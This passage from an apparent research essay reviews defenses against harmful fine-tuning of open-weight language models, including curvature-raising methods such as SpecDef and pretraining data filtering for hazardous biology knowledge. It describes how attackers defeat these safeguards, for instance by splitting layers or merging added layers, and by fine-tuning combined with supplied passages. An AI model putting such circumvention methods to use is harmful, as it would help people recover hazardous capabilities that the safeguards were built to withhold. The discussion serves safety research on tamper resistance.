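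The condition number, κ, is the largest curvature of the attacker's loss divided by the smallest. Imagine the loss as a long valley with a curvature of 10,000 across it and 1 along it, so that κ is 10,000. If each step is more than 0.0002 times the gradient, training bounces up the sides of the valley and out. At half that step size, each step covers one ten-thousandth of the remaining distance along the valley, so it takes about 6,900 steps to get halfway to the lowest point. In general, at the standard step size, the distance to the best weights θ* after *t* steps satisfies

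$$\lVert\theta_t-\theta^*\rVert^2\le\Big(1-\frac1\kappa\Big)^t\lVert\theta_0-\theta^*\rVert^2$$

This is an upper limit on the remaining distance, so a large κ allows slow training but doesn't ensure it. If the harmful weights lie straight across the valley, one step can reach them. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* and prove that the attacker's progress also depends on the size of the gradients along the way. Their method for language models therefore raises κ and flattens the harmful loss around the released weights, so a small step barely lowers it. They report that the models strongly resist harmful fine-tuning and stay almost as useful.

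This flattening could be gradient masking, since harmful weights might still be close by. A fair test would include an attacker who first moves the weights elsewhere, for instance by training on harmless data.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows how far this approach can go and why it can't stop a skilled attacker. Its method, SpecDef, multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a large factor and adds layers that cancel the effect, just as multiplying *x* by 1,000 and then by 0.001 gives *x* again. The model computes the same function as before, but the curvature is so large that fine-tuning breaks the model.

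They tested SpecDef on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had already gone through "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Without SpecDef, 26 to 120 steps of fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions above 60%. With SpecDef at a factor of 10,000, the model broke down within about 13 steps at every learning rate they tried.

However, an attacker can undo this defense by splitting each layer into *k* layers. Rosati and colleagues prove that this reduces a largest singular value of *M* to *M*^(1/*k*), so a value of 10,000 becomes 100 with two layers and 10 with four. The model grows in proportion to *k*, which is a modest increase for someone with enough computing power to fine-tune it. An attacker who recognizes SpecDef's extra layers can also merge them back into the originals. The theorem covers a broad class of defenses that work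 by raising curvature, and Rosati and colleagues say that flattening the loss is even easier to defeat, because it lets the attacker take larger steps.

SpecDef doesn't change the model's function, so its success against an unskilled attacker doesn't depend on how many directions carry refusals. If extra parameters help anyone here, they help the attacker, who uses them to restore normal training.

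### Knowledge the model never learned

Most of these defenses are meant to protect a model that already has the knowledge an attacker wants. The strongest alternative is to keep that knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing documents about hazardous biology from the pretraining data.

O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to compile a list of key terms from about 24,000 biology documents. Their stricter filter dropped every document with at least two of these terms, which removed about 8% of the main training set. A milder version used a small classifier in the last stage of pretraining to let harmless documents back in. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing.

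The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects. They substantially resisted learning hazardous biology during 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. That is more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues added to finished models could withstand. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid those safeguards but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

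Rosati and colleagues got a much less impressive result when they tested the strictly filtered model at several learning rates. At the highest rate, its accuracy on biology questions reached about 62% after 126 steps, about twice as many steps as TAR withstood. But their test probably measures something different from the one O'Brien and colleagues used, which left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the full set, picking the longest option scores 46%. The unfiltered model scored only a little over 50% on the full set, so reaching 62% took more than restoring what the filter had removed. Some of the gain may have come from learning how to take the test.

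O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that even 10,000 steps is not much for a determined attacker. Their attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power, since the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to build.

Filtered models did well on questions they couldn't otherwise answer when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, prevented this. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

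### Filtering in larger models and finer detail

Filtering out whole documents is crude, because a useful article may contain only one hazardous sentence. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, token filtering left the model about as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30.

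These factors describe how much medical knowledge the models failed to learn in pretraining, and attackers can recover it with much less compute. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest model to match the unfiltered model, they needed 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. Larger models also needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining compute. This is evidence against the idea that extra capacity makes a safeguard last, although filtering held up better than unlearning as models grew.

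In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further than filtering by also suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining. They mixed ordinary training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. At 1 billion parameters, raising the model to the unfiltered model's level took an attacker more than 20 times as many tokens as it did after filtering alone.

So how hard it is for a model to learn a subject later depends on more than whether it has seen the subject before. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes this point formally. If a developer filters out every harmful example, the weights contain no information about those examples, but this doesn't limit how quickly the model could learn from new ones. Rescaling some of an unfiltered model's attention weights made it slower to fine-tune than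 a filtered model, without changing what it computed. The speed of learning is therefore poor evidence of whether the model already knew the subject. Rosati and colleagues' attacker could undo this kind of change, whereas an attacker who wants missing knowledge has to supply it.

### Knowledge and behavior

Filtering training data seems to work much less well on behavior than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested another project's language models, trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and found them not consistently harder to tamper with than unfiltered ones. They suggest the difference arises because scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, while a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or try to help with a crime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that filtering seems more effective for broad fields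 of knowledge than for narrower behaviors.

Image generators have a similar problem. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that they still produced unsafe pictures after a classifier had removed everything it flagged as unsafe from their training data. With real web images, the rate of unsafe pictures was 23.1%. Further training on only safe pictures made the problem worse. A model can apparently combine harmless parts into unsafe content.

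Whether filtering refutes the high-dimension hypothesis depends on what safety is supposed to prevent. If the aim is to stop people who have the weights from easily getting hazardous knowledge, filtering is a counterexample to the claim that safety needs high dimension. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* have the same number of parameters as the unfiltered one, and they resist fine-tuning without relying on a refusal direction that an attacker could remove. Their resistance is limited, as is that of every other defense tested so far.

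Filtering doesn't test the hypothesis if the aim is for a model to know something and still refuse to misuse it. It removes the need for a refusal instead of making the refusal robust, and it also leaves the model less able to help doctors and vaccine researchers who need that knowledge. Rathi and Radford found that a model trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an unfiltered one, but the filtered model was probably learning to recognize a subject it hadn't been trained on. It had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer couldn't easily teach it to discuss some medical topics and refuse others.

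Many dangerous abilities are also general. A model that can find and fix software flaws has most of what it needs to exploit them, and no filter could remove the ability to exploit flaws without badly damaging the ability to find and fix them. For abilities like this, developers still have to rely on how the model behaves, and they can't yet use the law of robustness or the theories about weights to work out how many parameters or directions safe behavior would take.
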